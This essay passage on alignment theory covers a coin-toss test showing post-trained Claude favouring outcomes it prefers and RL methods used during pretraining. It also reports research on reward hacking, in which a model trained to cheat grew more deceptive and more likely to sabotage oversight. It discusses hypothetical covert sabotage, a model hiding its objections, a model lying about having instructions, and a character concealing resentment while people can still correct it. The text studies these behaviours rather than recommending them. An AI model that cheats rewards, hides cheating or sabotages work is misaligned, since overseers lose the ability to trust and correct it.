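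In the coin-toss test described earlier, a model predicts the toss that decides a user's next request. Marks and colleagues got a different result when they tried this test on Claude. In one example, heads meant the user would ask for the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's favourite tasks, and tails meant the user would ask for a program to help poison a city's water supply, one of its least favourite. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%.

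Marks and colleagues repeated this with 50 prompts, pairing five preferred tasks with five disliked ones and switching which side of the coin went with which task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave substantially more probability to the results it preferred, while its base model typically stayed near 50%. Nguyen found the same contrast in open models.

As a forecast of a fair coin, the post-trained model's answer is very poor. If only the two results count, 88% and 1% become 98.9% and 1.1%, and the expected loss is

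½ × 0.02 + ½ × 6.48 = 3.25 bits

compared with 1 bit for an even forecast. Post-training focuses on the Assistant's turns, but it also changed how the network predicts what happens to a user's coin. So the network is no longer a pure predictor of text.

On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired preferences like the Assistant's. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have leaked into everything the network writes, including the user's words. Marks and colleagues add a third possibility, that the network has learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. They don't say how the router view would explain the result. A mechanism that only chose who speaks in the Assistant's turns couldn't explain it, so the router would have to operate in the user's turns too.

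They don't think the experiment strongly favours any of these views. It might help distinguish them to have a hostile narrator, written to be as unlike the Assistant as possible, report the toss. If the bias remained, leaked personality traits would be a less convincing explanation.

### Rewarding thoughts during pretraining

Since 2025, researchers have also used reinforcement learning during pretraining, although janus's argument assumed that pretraining would not include it. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a model reads part of a document, writes out some reasoning, and then guesses what comes next. The reward is 1 if the guess matches the document and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and training makes the reasoning behind correct guesses more likely.

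"Reinforcement Pre-Training" used 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, and trained only at positions that were hard for a small model to predict. At the hardest positions in new text, next-token accuracy rose from 20.4% without reasoning to 23.8% with it. But the starting point was a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from a stronger one, so "pre-training" describes the kind of task better than the stage of training.

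Unlike log loss, this reward isn't strictly proper. In the Walden Pond example, a model would get the most reward by always guessing "blue" rather than giving an honest forecast.

RLP, a method from NVIDIA, keeps the logarithm. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, have the model write a thought before it predicts a token, and reward the thought by how much it helps:

reward = log p(next token | context, thought) − log p̄(next token | context)

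Here p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the same network, which predicts without a thought. If a thought doubles the probability of the real next token, say from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is one bit, and if it halves the probability, the reward is minus one bit. On average, the reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy, so it is highest when the thought leads to an accurate forecast. The method omits the ordinary next-token loss and directly trains only the thought tokens.

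On a set of mathematics and science tests, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model averaged 30.3. Further next-token training raised the average to 30.9, while RLP on the same text raised it to 36.0. After all the versions received the same post-training, RLP's lead over further next-token training narrowed to 42.5 against 39.9.

In both methods, the model produces its own text, and training scores that text by its results. This removes one premise of the simulator argument, so a model could learn to choose words for their later effects, which teacher forcing alone never rewards.

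The effects that count are still very limited, however. A thought can't change the document, so a model gains nothing by making the world more predictable or by influencing a reader. RLP also doesn't reward a model for making its predictions without thoughts worse so that its thoughts look more useful. Training compares several thoughts at the same position, and the second term of the reward is the same for all of them, so it cancels out. Cohen and Hutter's argument therefore still applies, as it concerns a part of the network whose actions affect only the computation inside the predictor.

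Later methods vary the target. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) first gives the model some supervised training in following instructions, then has it predict the next sentence. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) applies rewards to a few difficult tokens and the ordinary loss to the many easy ones. *LoopRPT* (2026) extends the idea to networks that refine their internal state several times before each prediction. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) points out that the rewards in this line of work still come from predicting the original text.

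*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) departs from that by having a post-trained model judge several possible continuations of a passage for quality, safety and factual accuracy. These can include the original text, a rewritten version, and attempts by the new model being trained. The judge tends to prefer the original or the rewrite at first, and picks the new model's attempts more often as that model improves. This changes the simulator argument much more than rewarding a thought does, because the goal is no longer to match what people wrote, and the judge's preferences enter the new model before post-training begins. A base model trained this way might not stay neutral about the coin.

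Developers can also start ordinary reinforcement learning much sooner. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved a one-billion-parameter model's performance on school mathematics after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. If developers mix the stages like this, "base model" will no longer mean a model trained only to predict text.

### Learning to cheat for reward

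Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to cheat, if the scoring has loopholes. Wang and colleagues studied a model trained to cheat on real programming problems. It gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions, but it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Reinforcement learning could strengthen this behaviour directly. A model that gets reward for cheating may get more reward if it hides the cheating from whoever checks its work, and that habit is useful whatever character the model plays. This explanation is simpler than saying that the model is imitating a dishonest human. Pretraining data does offer such characters, since students cheat in exams and lie about it and fiction is full of swindlers, but we can find a character to fit almost any behaviour after the fact.

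Both explanations can be partly right. The model's "toxic persona" feature also became more active, so the model seems to have picked up some traits of a bad character along with the cheating.

Covert sabotage would be a better case for personas, for example if a model objected to a research project and handed in deliberately poor work instead of refusing.

The employee who disapproves of a project and quietly does it badly is a familiar type, and Marks and colleagues also describe how training might select for an Assistant like that. Developers who want a model to keep its instructions confidential could train it to say that it has none, or to say that it can't share them. The first option teaches it to lie, and they predict that the Assistant would become more willing to lie about other things. Similarly, a developer who penalised open refusals might get an Assistant that hides its objections.

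Even so, resembling a familiar type wouldn't prove that a character caused the sabotage. If such sabotage became more common during reinforcement learning, rewards might have gradually selected a less candid character, or they might have taught the network a behavior that no character explains. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by applying Wang and colleagues' method to checkpoints from the training run and checking whether features for dishonest or resentful characters became more active as the sabotage increased.

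### No superhuman character to copy

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an online essay, accepts the persona selection model for the sake of argument but argues that it will fail for superintelligence. The training text describes people and fictional machines, but it contains no record of how a real superintelligence behaves. As reinforcement learning makes a model more capable, the model will form concepts that none of its characters had, and it will have to extrapolate what a kind Assistant would do about them. The essay illustrates this with nonsense words, asking what today's Claude would think about "plorking" humanity's "greenge".

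People's values also change as they learn, but the essay argues that reward-based training would change a model's values by a different process. No one who wanted to grow wiser would choose to be rewarded for solving huge numbers of mathematics and programming problems. The essay says human values are complex and easy to get wrong, so even a well-meaning Assistant could end up wanting a future that people would hate.

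One commenter replies that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no example to follow either, so the problem isn't specific to language models. Another doubts that a model would at some point notice it is superintelligent and have to guess how such a being behaves. This commenter thinks the traits that post-training has strengthened would probably persist, so the danger is a character that resented its work all along and hid this while people could still correct it. They suggest first using AI systems of about human ability to do the safety research.

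The second reply is plausible for traits the Assistant already shows, such as politeness or honesty about familiar things. It helps less with new questions, because the persona model's predictions come from regularities in human text. A network can connect insecure code with malice because people who write insecure code are more likely to be malicious, but human text doesn't show which values tend to go with abilities that no person has had.
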